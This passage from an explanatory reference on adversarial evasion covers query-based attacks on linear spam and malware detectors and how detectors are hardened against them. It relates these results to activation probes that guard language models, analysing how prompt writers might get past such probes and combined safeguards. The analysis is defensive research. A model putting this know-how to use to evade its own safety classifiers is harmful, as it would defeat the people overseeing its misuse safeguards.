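A family of classifiers is learnable within a factor k if some procedure always finds a passing message whose cost is at most k times the minimum, using only polynomially many queries. In the toy example, a factor of two would allow the attacker up to four changes. "Polynomially many" means the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here, that size is the number of features together with the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two starting messages. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no features doesn't qualify, because it takes 2ⁿ queries,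 which is more than a million for 20 features.

Some classifiers are not learnable in this sense. Lowd and Meek give the example of one that passes exactly two combinations of features and flags all others. An attacker who starts with the combination that is less useful to them can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of combinations. A linear classifier is much easier to explore because each feature changes the score in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever the other features are.

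### What Lowd and Meek proved

When features can take any numerical value and the attacker's cost function is linear, linear classifiers are learnable within a factor of 1 + ε for any ε above zero. An attacker can therefore evade the classifier at a cost within 10% of the minimum, or within 1% with more queries.

The proof relies on the score and the cost both being weighted sums. The lowest-cost disguise therefore changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost, because changing any other feature would move the score less for the same total cost. So the attacker only has to compare the weights. Starting from the flagged message, the attacker changes its features one at a time to match the passing message until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must affect the score, so the attacker repeatedly halves the range of its possible values until the message is almost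 exactly at the boundary. The attacker then measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the verdict again, with a shorter distance indicating a larger weight. Each halving takes one query, so ten queries narrow a range about a thousandfold.

This result doesn't transfer directly to email. The smallest change that disguises a message might be to repeat one word hundreds of times, but many filters record only whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek therefore also studied Boolean features, which are either present or absent. They found that even deciding whether a particular word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

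The proof converts a hard problem, subset sum, into a question about a filter. Subset sum asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. Suppose that a filter's weights are the numbers in the list, its threshold is the target, and one extra word has a weight between 0 and 1. The extra word can change the verdict only when the weights of the other words in a message add up to exactly the threshold. So anyone who could always tell whether the extra word can ever change the verdict could also solve subset sum. The problem is just as hard for someone who knows all the weights.

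The attacker doesn't need to solve it, however. Lowd and Meek proved that when features are Boolean and all changes count equally, an attacker can efficiently find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the ideal spam. The attacker starts with the passing message and lists every way it differs from the ideal spam. The attacker then shortens the list by undoing unnecessary changes and by replacing any two changes with a single new one, stopping when any further step would cause the filter to flag the message.

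In the toy filter, suppose the passing message contains only "thesis" and "meeting", and the ideal spam contains only "free" and "pills". The passing message scores −4.5 and differs from the ideal in four words. Adding "pills" raises the score to −2.0, and then adding "free" raises it to −0.5, so the message still passes with both. Removing either "thesis" or "meeting" would then push the score above 0, so both must stay. The message now differs from the ideal in two words, the minimum in this case.

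The result can never require more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose some other passing message needed fewer than half as many. Those changes would also have to lower the spam score enough for the message to pass, so the most helpful one would lower it by more than the two least helpful changes on the attacker's list combined. The procedure would then have swapped those two changes for that one instead of stopping. Lowd and Meek proved this only for uniform costs, so the guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who finds some words much harder to change than others.

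### The spam experiment

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of the Boolean procedure on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters trained on the Hotmail messages from their good-word study. The simulated attacker used one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. Each added or obscured word counted as one change. They ran the procedure 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list and compared the results with the true minimum number of changes, which they could calculate because they knew the filters' weights.

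| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
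| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median disguise was at most 17% larger than the minimum in every combination, and the worst was 50% larger, well within the 100% that the theorem allows. Using a list of 1,000 words instead of the dictionary cut the median number of queries by about 90% and added only a few words to the disguise. As in the good-word study, the maximum entropy filter was easier to evade.

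These figures exclude failed runs. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the attacker could not begin because it never found a single word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek let the attacker change only words in the message body during this first step, and other features sometimes decided the verdict on their own. They expected that a different pair of starting messages would probably solve the problem, but did not report testing this. The query counts probably overstate what a skilled spammer would need, because Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyse. Their good-word search, which used knowledge about spam, needed only a few thousand queries on the same mail.

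All these results assume that the attacker sees only a yes or a no. An attacker who also sees the filter's scores can learn far more. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that such an attacker can calculate all the weights of a linear classifier with D features from D + 1 queries by solving a set of linear equations. For the toy filter, six messages would be enough.

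### Curved boundaries

A linear classifier divides feature space with a flat boundary. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) extended the theory to many classifiers with curved boundaries. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. A classifier is convex-inducing if either its flagged region or its passing region is convex. Both regions are convex when the boundary is flat. An anomaly detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal network traffic is also convex-inducing, because its passing region is a ball.

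For linear costs, Nelson and colleagues found procedures that come as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes with polynomially many queries, whether the convex region is the one the classifier flags or the one it passes. The argument is simplest when the flagged region is convex. With D features, the points within a given cost of the ideal message form a diamond with 2D corners, each of which changes one feature up or down. If the classifier flags every corner, it also flags everything inside the diamond, because the flagged region is convex, so any successful disguise must cost more. If the classifier passes a corner, the attacker has found a disguise at that cost. Repeating the test with larger or smaller diamonds narrows down the minimum.

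Nelson and colleagues reduced the number of queries for this case to the order of L + D√L, where L is the number of halvings needed for the desired precision. Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers needed on the order of L × D. In the worst case, any method needs at least as many queries as the larger of L and D. When only the passing region is convex, the procedure needs on the order of D⁵ queries, which is ten billion for 100 features, so a polynomial guarantee can still be useless in practice.

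These procedures never map the whole boundary. Copying a convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, because every part of the surface may curve differently. An attacker who only wants to evade the classifier can leave most of the boundary unexplored, provided that every boundary consistent with the answers so far would let through the same message, one changed little from what the attacker wanted to send. This advantage disappears when the boundary is flat, because one weight per feature and a threshold describe it completely. Nelson and colleagues report that copying a flat boundary takes as many queries as evading it.

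The guarantee also depends on how the attacker measures the size of a disguise. If the measure is straight-line distance instead of a sum of separate changes, the diamond becomes a ball, which has no corners to test. Nelson and colleagues proved that under this measure, if the flagged region can be any convex shape, every procedure needs exponentially many queries in the worst case to find a disguise within a fixed factor of the smallest. This result doesn't protect a linear classifier, because an attacker who has learned its weights can calculate the smallest disguise under other measures too.

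### Do the assumptions hold for a probe?

As a function of activations, a linear probe fits the theory well. If it averages its scores over a prompt of fixed length, its boundary is flat. If it reports the highest average over short windows, the passing region is convex, because a prompt passes only when every window's average is below the threshold. Probes that first put the activations through a small neural network, as some of the Gemini designs do, generally fall outside the family of classifiers the theory covers. Even for linear probes, the theorems apply only to an attacker who can choose the activations.

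The proofs assume that an attacker can change one feature while holding the rest fixed. Spammers could more or less choose their features, but Lowd and Meek described free choice as an idealisation even for them. Nelson and colleagues warned that queries have to be real objects, such as emails, and that finding one with a desired set of features is generally difficult. Malware researchers later studied this difficulty in its own right. The assumption fails completely for a prompt writer, who can't change one activation without changing others.

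Most combinations of activations don't correspond to any prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied steering, in which a researcher with access to a model's internals adds a fixed list of numbers to its activations to change its behaviour. They proved that, under assumptions they consider realistic for trained models, almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations. A context window can hold only a finite number of different prompts, whereas activations can vary continuously, so prompts can produce only isolated points among the possible activations. The proof extends a result from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Searches on three open models also failed to find prompts whose activations matched the steered ones.

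Mishra and colleagues conclude that success in steering a model is not evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. Likewise, a researcher who gets past a probe by editing activations directly has not shown that a user could do so by writing text. But the theorem concerns exact matches, and an evader can use any activations on the passing side of the threshold. Every harmless prompt that the probe passes produces such activations. The evader's prompt must also obtain the dangerous answer, and the theorem doesn't address whether a prompt can do both.

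The theorems also assume that the attacker can see the classifier's verdict. A spammer with a test account can see whether a message arrives, but someone querying a probed model sees only the combined result of several safeguards. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a cascade in which an exchange that the probe flags may still go through. Kramár and colleagues tested a different arrangement for Gemini, in which the probe decided alone when its score was very low or very high, and a language model decided the cases in between. A refusal may also come from the model's own training rather than from a detector. An attacker can still see whether the whole system answers, and the aim is to get past the whole system. But the theorems cover only linear and convex-inducing classifiers, and nobody has shown that such a combination is either.

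The attacker's loss is harder to measure for a prompt than for an email. Lowd and Meek could count changed words and treat the total as the spammer's loss. A person seeking dangerous help loses answer quality, which doesn't fall by a fixed amount per unit of activation. The person can't calculate this loss in advance, and a novice may be unable to judge it even after reading the answer. Many different wordings may also work equally well, so some changes involve no loss. This gives the attacker more freedom but weakens the guarantee. Nelson and colleagues note that when some features can be changed without loss, a lossless disguise may exist but lie arbitrarily far away, and the search for it can become intractable.

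Finally, the theorems count queries but attach no penalty to them, and they assume that the classifier stays the same throughout the attack. These assumptions favor the attacker even in spam filtering. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues observe that large numbers of queries take resources and arouse suspicion, and that attackers respond by opening several accounts or slowing down. The convex procedures are especially conspicuous because they start from the message the attacker wants to send. With a language model, such queries would be repeated requests for forbidden help, made from accounts that the company can inspect and close. How badly the no-penalty assumption fails therefore depends on how closely the company watches and how easily a banned user can return.

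So an attacker facing a probe can't choose its features freely, and the attacker's cost isn't a known linear function of those features. The attacker can see a verdict only from the system as a whole, and whether they can keep querying without being punished depends on the company. Without these assumptions, the theorems no longer guarantee that an attacker can find a low-cost disguise with a reasonable number of queries, but they don't guarantee safety either. Lowd and Meek proved that certain conditions are sufficient for efficient evasion, not that they are necessary, and the exponential lower bounds of Nelson and colleagues also assume an idealised attacker who chooses points in feature space. An attacker may also have some easier method that the theory doesn't consider. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks,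 which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

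## What did malware research show about changing real files instead of features?

The theorems about queries assume the attacker can choose any combination of features. Malware researchers had to drop that assumption because an altered malware program must still run. They found that this requirement makes evasion more laborious but doesn't prevent it. Several detectors that had seemed robust when researchers altered lists of features failed when they altered real files. A prompt writer faces a similar requirement, since a disguised request is useless unless the model still answers it well.

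### Drebin, a linear detector for Android apps

Much of this research attacked the same target, an Android malware detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Drebin*. Drebin examines an app without running it and records which of about 545,000 features it contains. A feature might be a permission that the app requests, a call to a sensitive system function, or a network address in its code. Every feature has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the features present:

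score = Σ w_s, over every feature s that the app contains

Drebin flags an app if its score exceeds a threshold, so it works like a linear spam filter with app features in place of words. Arp and colleagues fitted the weights with a linear support vector machine on two thirds of a collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. On the remaining third, Drebin caught 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Three earlier methods caught between 10% and 50% at the same false positive rate.

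The heaviest weights often belong to features that the malware needs. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) reports that 54% of the malware in a version of this collection requested permission to send text messages, compared with 3% of the benign apps. One large family, FakeInstaller, makes money by sending messages to premium-rate numbers that its creators own. For that family, the function call that sends a message had a weight of 1.12, and the permission to do so had a weight of 0.84.

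Changing those two entries from "present" to "absent" lowers an app's Drebin score by 1.96, but an app without those features can't send the messages, so it earns nothing. Adding features typical of benign apps sacrifices less, and Arp and colleagues acknowledged that attackers might lower an app's score that way, as spammers did with good words. This is harder than typing a good word, because a malware author has to add something to a program without breaking it.

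### What a real attack has to satisfy

Computing an app's features is easy, but no general procedure turns a list of features back into an app. Many different apps share the same list, and some lists don't correspond to any working app. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on an attack that must produce a real object:

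- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker is able to make. A malware author may be able to add code safely but not to remove any.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object still does what the attacker wants. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on a set of tests.
- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement.
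- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the changes survive any cleaning before classification, such as removing redundant code from a program or compressing an image.

Meeting these constraints usually alters more features than the attacker intended. A new call to a system function, for example, needs valid parameters and the code on which it depends, and Drebin may count those too. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features. If δ stands for the intended changes and η for the side effects, a linear detector's score becomes

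new score = old score + w·δ + w·η

Suppose an app scores 2.0 above the threshold and the intended changes lower its score by 2.5. According to the feature list, the app should now pass, at 0.5 below the threshold. But if side effects add 0.8, the real app ends up 0.3 above the threshold and the detector still flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker, but the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

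Pierazzi and colleagues proved two results about how attacks on feature lists relate to attacks with real files. First, a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the feature list would evade the detector, because every altered app has its own feature list. Second, a successful change to the feature list guarantees a real attack if the attacker also knows how to change every feature independently and by any amount. That is possible with the pixels of an image, but not usually with software, so an attack that works on an app's feature list may not be achievable with a real app.

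The first result seems to let defenders show, without building any malware, that a detector is safe against attackers with particular limits. They could search the feature lists that those limits permit and declare the detector safe if none passed. If they assume that an attacker can change at most 20 features, or can add features but never remove them, the search doesn't show that the detector is safe against attackers who can do more.

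### The test on Drebin

Pierazzi and colleagues then tested an automated attack that produced real apps. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and gave the simulated attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its weights. They split the apps into training and test sets at random instead of by date. With a split by date, some malware might have escaped detection just because it was newer than the training data.

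They attacked both Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin trained to spread weight over more features. For each detector, they tried to alter every malicious test app it had caught. In one setting they aimed only for a score below the detection threshold, and in the other for a score well within the range of ordinary benign apps.

| | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious test apps caught before alteration | 5,330 of 5,952 | 4,108 of 5,952 |
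| Alterations completed, aiming just to pass | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Alterations completed, aiming for a clearly benign score | 85% | 73.3% |
| Completed apps that evaded the detector | 100% | 100% |

Every app that the software finished altering got past its target detector. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The software couldn't finish altering some apps, which the researchers blamed on bugs in the program-analysis software they used. A determined attacker could presumably fix those bugs. Even if the unfinished apps count as failures, at least 73% of the malware that each detector had caught evaded it after being altered.

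The evidence that the altered apps still worked is good but incomplete. The researchers designed the alterations to leave the malicious behaviour intact and checked that the apps installed and started on a simulated phone, but they couldn't test everything each app might do. The attacker also had full knowledge of the detector, which makes this a worst case, so the results don't show how well someone without the weights would have done.

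### Why counting changed features was misleading

Sec-SVM's designers had measured its robustness by how many features an attacker must change. By that measure the hardening worked, since Pierazzi and colleagues had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade Drebin. But the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because one realistic change to a program can alter many features at once. The researchers also compared general statistics of the altered apps and found little difference between those made to evade Drebin and those made to evade Sec-SVM. Most apps in both groups were within the normal range for benign software. They concluded that counting changed features overestimates how robust a detector is.

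Having to change more features probably did hinder attackers with cruder tools. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier attack on Android detectors broke most of the apps it altered, with failures after ten or more modifications on average. Evading Sec-SVM took changes to more than 50 features on average, so they thought the earlier attack would probably have failed against it. Sec-SVM lost that protection once someone built a tool that could make larger changes without breaking the app.

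Researchers had already seen a similar failure with malicious PDF files. Hidost, a detector that checks for 6,087 features of a PDF's internal structure, was designed to resist evasion. Its designers tested it by altering feature lists to imitate benign files as closely as they thought an attacker could. The number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. The designers suggested that a complicated nonlinear calculation, which was hard to reverse, lay between the features an attacker could control and those the classifier used.

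Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) repeated the test with real files in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*. They chose 500 malicious PDFs that Hidost and a copy of another detector, PDFrate, both caught. Their program randomly changed the files and received the detector's score for each new version, but had no access to the detector's weights. They opened the new versions in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to confirm that each still tried to contact the same internet addresses as the original. For each of the 500 files, the program found a working version that evaded Hidost and one that evaded PDFrate. On an ordinary desktop computer, this took an average of 5 minutes per file for Hidost and 16 minutes for PDFrate.

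Hidost's designers assumed that attackers could only add content, because removing any would break the malware. But most of the versions that evaded Hidost had lost some content and still worked. The wrong assumption doesn't fully explain the failure, since 761 of the 2,859 successful versions only added features. The original test had therefore also missed successful attacks of the kind it allowed.

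Xu and colleagues blamed the features themselves. In one file they analysed, the feature that mattered most to PDFrate was the number of fonts. Most malicious files in the training data contained no fonts, because their authors hadn't bothered to include any text. The lack of fonts was a good clue in the training data, but had nothing to do with what made the files dangerous. Xu and colleagues recommended deeper features, based on what a file means or does, which an attacker couldn't change without disrupting the malicious behaviour.

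Failing to test real files can also make attackers look more successful than they are. Berger, Dvir and Hajaj (2022), in *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*, reviewed a decade of attacks on Android detectors and found that most of the studies never checked whether the altered apps still worked. Some reported evasion rates may therefore count broken programs as successes. When Xu and colleagues were choosing how to check their PDFs, they found that tools that only looked for malicious code inside a file accepted many versions in which the code would never have run.

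### Applying the framework to prompts

For a probed language model, the prompt text belongs to the problem space and the activations to the feature space. Pierazzi and colleagues define features broadly enough to include numbers a neural network computes internally, so their framework applies unchanged.

The prompt writer has more freedom than the malware author in one respect, because one wrong instruction may crash a program, but a language model can usually interpret a clumsy sentence, and the same request can be worded in many ways. Plausibility matters less at first because a machine reads the prompt first, but it becomes important if a second classifier or a human reviewer checks the exchange. The behaviour to preserve is the model's answer, which must still be correct and detailed enough to use.

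Every edit changes many activations at once, so side effects are much more extensive than in software. The PDF research gives reason to doubt that this makes a probe very hard to evade. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked the version of PDFrate then running as a public online service. They noted that its features depended heavily on one another, which made them difficult for an attacker to control. They could set only about a sixth of the features freely and increase another sixth. Even so, their changes to 100 malicious files lowered PDFrate's scores from almost 100% to a median of about 33%, or about 28% when the attacker also knew the training data and the type of classifier.

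The explanation Hidost's designers gave for its apparent robustness resembles an argument for probes, that a prompt writer can't work backwards from the activations they want to a suitable text. Xu and colleagues didn't need to work backwards, because they could try real files and observe the results. Their program saw the exact score each time, which a chatbot's users do not. But in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), Dang, Huang and Chang evaded the same two PDF detectors with a 100% success rate using more limited feedback.

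An attacker who has the weights of both the model and the probe has an advantage that Drebin's attackers lacked. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that when a neural network produces the features, an attacker can use calculus to find which changes to the input would lower the score. This doesn't work on Drebin, whose features record whether particular strings are present. The advantage is limited, because text changes in whole tokens, not by tiny amounts.

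However, a probe comes closer than PDFrate did to using the deeper features that Xu and colleagues recommended. The activations that produce a model's answer are more closely related to the purpose of a request than a PDF's font count is to whether the file is dangerous. The probe may still use the wrong information. For example, it may learn to recognise an incidental style shared by the harmful prompts in its training data.

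The research on Sec-SVM and Hidost also suggests that testing a probe with real prompts and examining the answers is more informative than calculating how far the activations must move before the probe passes a harmful prompt. Even if that distance is large, the probe may not be safe, because a small change in wording might move the activations a long way, just as one change to an app can alter many of Drebin's features.

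### How much a disguise costs the attacker

Cunningham and colleagues measured part of this loss of capability by giving Claude Opus 4 a science test, GPQA Diamond. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguising jailbreak and to 49% under another. These drops are larger than they look, because the test is multiple-choice with four options and guessing would score about 25%. Without a jailbreak, Claude scored about 49 percentage points above guessing. The first jailbreak cut that margin to about 7 points, or 15% of the original, and the second cut it to 24 points, or about half. Cunningham and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found that jailbreaks make models less capable.

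In a real attack, however, losing half of that margin may not make the answers safe. When Anthropic paid people to attack its safeguards, it judged their success by the content of the answers, much as Xu and colleagues used a sandbox to check their PDFs. Graders listed the details that a harmful answer to each question would contain, and counted an answer as harmful if it had at least half as many of those details as the answer from a model without safeguards.

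Because the two jailbreaks reduced accuracy by very different amounts, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce it less. A defender needs to know the minimal adversarial cost, which here is the smallest loss of accuracy that evasion requires. Testing a particular jailbreak can show only that this minimum is no higher than the loss from that jailbreak. Both jailbreaks targeted classifiers that read text, so the results also don't show how much accuracy an attacker would lose by evading a probe.

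An attacker who disguises a request still needs a useful answer, which probably makes misuse harder in some subjects than in others. Xu and colleagues could automatically check about 1,000 altered PDFs an hour to confirm that they still worked. Someone who asks a model for attack software can often test the result in a similar way, discard what fails and try again. Instructions for making a biological or chemical weapon are much slower and more dangerous to test, so an error caused by the disguise is more likely to go unnoticed.

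## Can a linear detector be trained to be harder to evade?

Training can make a linear detector harder to evade, though usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Spam and malware researchers found ways to increase the number of features an attacker must change and to make one kind of change useless. Each defence assumes that certain changes are easy for an attacker, and most of these assumptions fit activations poorly. Anthropic has improved its probes by changing their training in other ways, but it measured the gains on a fixed set of jailbreaks, not against attackers trying to get past each version.

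Accuracy on ordinary mail gives a designer little help in choosing a robust filter. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, compared eight linear spam filters with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. Four were support vector machines (SVMs) and four used logistic regression. The two methods performed very similarly on unaltered mail, whatever the vocabulary size. The researchers then simulated a spammer who knew the filters' weights and could add or obscure words. Every filter let all the spam through after 30 to 50 changes per message.

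### Spreading the weight evenly

An attacker trying to make as few changes as possible will start with the most heavily weighted features, so one defence is to limit the weight of each feature. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) worked out how much this protects a detector like Drebin, a linear Android malware detector whose features are each either present (1) or absent (0).

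Suppose an attacker alters K features of a malicious app x to produce x′. The constant b is the same before and after, so the score falls by

w·x − w·x′ = Σ w_i (x_i − x′_i), over the K altered features

Each altered feature switches between 0 and 1, so it can lower the score by at most the absolute value of its weight, |w_i|. The attacker does best by altering the K features with the largest absolute weights, which gives

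fall in score / K ≤ average of the K largest |w_i| ≤ max |w_i|

If an app scores s above the threshold, the attacker must alter at least s / max |w_i| features to get it past the detector. To raise this minimum, the designer has to reduce the largest weight while keeping the scores of malicious apps high, which means relying on more features. Halving every weight along with the threshold wouldn't change the minimum, because s would halve too.

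Here are two invented detectors with ten features each and a threshold of 0. Their absolute weights add up to 10 in both cases.

| | Concentrated weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious feature A | +4 | +1 |
| Suspicious features B to E, each | +0.5 | +1 |
| Innocent feature F | −2 | −1 |
| Innocent features G to J, each | −0.5 | −1 |
| Constant | −2.5 | −1.5 |

An app with all five suspicious features and no innocent ones scores 3.5 on both detectors. Removing feature A lowers its score on the concentrated detector to −0.5, so one change is enough to evade it. On the even detector, the app still scores 0.5 after three changes, so the attacker needs a fourth. But the even detector misses an app whose only suspicious feature is A, because that app scores −0.5. The concentrated detector scores it 1.5 and flags it.

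Demontis and colleagues applied the idea to Drebin's SVM by adding one condition, called a box constraint, to its training:

lower limit ≤ w_i ≤ upper limit, for every feature i

The result was Sec-SVM, the hardened detector that Pierazzi and colleagues later evaded. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to separate malware from benign apps, as before. After each step, it moves any weight outside the limits back to the nearest limit, so the detector has to rely more on other features. The researchers tried nine pairs of limits and chose the pair with the best combination of accuracy and resistance to simulated attacks, with accuracy counting for much more.

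The experiments used about 127,000 apps, with 30,000 at a time for training, and kept the 10,000 most informative features. They compared Sec-SVM with an ordinary SVM and with an older way of evening out weights, which averages 50 SVMs, each trained on a random part of the training data and half of the features. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the averaged one and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker who knew all the weights could lower the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% with two changes to each malicious app, but needed 15 changes to lower Sec-SVM's rate that far.

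The loss of accuracy was small in this test. Without an attack, the averaged SVMs caught more than 96% of the malware and Sec-SVM caught slightly less. The loss may be larger on other data. On the newer apps that Pierazzi and colleagues used, Sec-SVM caught 69% of the unaltered malware, while Drebin caught 90%.

Demontis and colleagues acknowledged that no choice of weights could withstand unlimited changes. In one of their simulated attacks, the attacker made the malware's features resemble those of benign apps without knowing the detector's weights. After enough changes, the malware and the benign apps had almost the same features, so no classifier using those features could have separated them accurately. The researchers expected that so many changes would often break a real app. They also trained a version of Sec-SVM only on features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions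 and components, because attackers can't easily remove these features. This version was significantly worse at catching ordinary malware.

A designer also can't judge a classifier's robustness just from how even its weights are. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016) trained 200 linear spam filters on different samples of email. They found almost no correlation between the evenness of a filter's weights and the number of words a spammer had to change to evade it. They suggested this may be because evenness takes no account of the data. For instance, a large negative weight on an innocent word doesn't help a spammer whose message already contains that word. But these filters differed only through chance differences in their training samples, so the result doesn't contradict the gain that Sec-SVM achieved by forcing its weights to be much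 more even.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

Regularisation is a milder way to limit weights, because it penalises large weights during training but doesn't forbid them. Lowd and Meek found that a stronger penalty made a maximum entropy filter harder to evade with good words, though it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

The best penalty depends on the kind of change the attacker makes. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2016) uses an earlier theorem to explain why. Under mild assumptions, training an SVM with a penalty on its weights is equivalent to training it to withstand the worst shift in its training examples, up to some total size. The matching penalty depends on how the size of the shift is measured. The table shows how far a shift of size c can lower a linear score.

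| How to measure the attacker's change | Largest fall in score | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes to all features | c × max \|w_i\| | Largest absolute weight |
| Straight-line distance | c × √(Σ w_i²) | Length of the weight list, as in an ordinary SVM |
| Largest change to any one feature | c × Σ \|w_i\| | Sum of absolute weights |

A spammer who wants to change as few words as possible is limited by the sum of the changes, so the best defence is to penalise the detector's largest weight during training. In tests on a spam filter that used 200 words and a detector of malicious PDF files that used 114 features, an SVM with this penalty kept its accuracy better than SVMs with other penalties as the attacker changed more features.

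Penalising the largest weight leaves almost every feature with some weight. Penalising the sum of absolute weights has the opposite effect. It sets many weights to exactly zero, which saves memory and processing time on a phone but leaves the attacker fewer features to change. The researchers therefore proposed a compromise:

penalty = (1 − ρ) × Σ |w_i| + ρ × max |w_i|

Raising ρ from 0 towards 1 gives up sparsity for security. In their tests, the compromise gave reasonable security with many more zero weights.

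Sparsity matters less for a probe, which needs very little computation. But the case for even weights is also weaker, because it depends on the attacker changing a few features by a lot, whereas editing a prompt changes thousands of activations at once.

Suppose a probe reads 5,000 activations and gives each a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An edit that moves every activation by 0.1 in the direction that helps the attacker lowers the score by 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5. If another probe has the same sum of squared weights but uses only one activation, that activation's weight is about 0.71, and the same edit lowers the score by only about 0.07. Spreading the weights evenly therefore makes a probe easier to evade with this kind of edit. The effect of a real edit probably falls between these two extremes, since a prompt writer can't choose the direction in which each activation moves.

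The evenness of a probe's weights also depends on a partly arbitrary choice of axes for describing the activations. The same probe described along rotated axes has different individual weights but gives exactly the same verdicts. The sum of its squared weights doesn't change, so the ordinary penalty on that sum avoids this problem. The two studies of even weights tested only conventional features, such as words and permissions, so they don't show which penalty would make a probe hardest to evade.

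### Ignoring evidence of innocence

Even weights make good-word attacks longer. A detector can also make them useless by refusing to count anything in a message's favour. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this by requiring every weight to be zero or positive. With features that are either present or absent, the detector then flags an input when

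w·x ≥ |b|, with every w_i ≥ 0

Adding a feature can raise the left side or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. In the toy spam filter from the start of this reference, "thesis" and "meeting" would have weights of zero, so adding them to "Free pills today" would have no effect. Training still uses legitimate mail, which determines how much suspicious evidence the filter requires before it flags a message. The training procedure enforces the rule by setting any negative weight to zero after each step.

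Fleshman and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector but let the attacker only add content to a file or email. They tested two malware detectors trained on two million files. One was MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and the other was a logistic regression on six-byte sequences. They also trained logistic regression spam filters on public email collections from 2006 and 2007.

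| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion by additions, ordinary | Evasion by additions, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

Adding seven words made the ordinary spam filters fail completely in the 2006 test, and adding four did so in the 2007 test. The non-negative filters resisted any number of added words, but they made about five times as many errors on unaltered mail in 2006 and about 20 times as many in 2007. They missed more spam and flagged more legitimate mail. For malware, most of the extra errors were missed malicious files.

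The few files that evaded the non-negative MalConv did so because of how it handles padding. MalConv fills the space after a short file with a special padding value, and in training it had learned to count that value as slight evidence of malware, probably because malicious files tended to be shorter. Adding bytes to a small file replaced some of the padding, so an attacker who only added content still removed features that counted against the file. Random bytes worked just as well as carefully chosen ones.

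Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, extended the idea beyond weighted sums. A classifier f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is larger in x than in x′. Their classifier combined many decision trees, which they trained so that raising a feature's value could never lower the result. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every parameter, but it covers only changes in one direction. The researchers therefore examined how easily an attacker could switch each feature on or off. Malware can easily import extra system functions that it never uses, for example, but it can't easily do without the ones it needs. They dropped features that an attacker could switch freely in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. This left them with 8 of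 the original 13 categories, one of them only in part.

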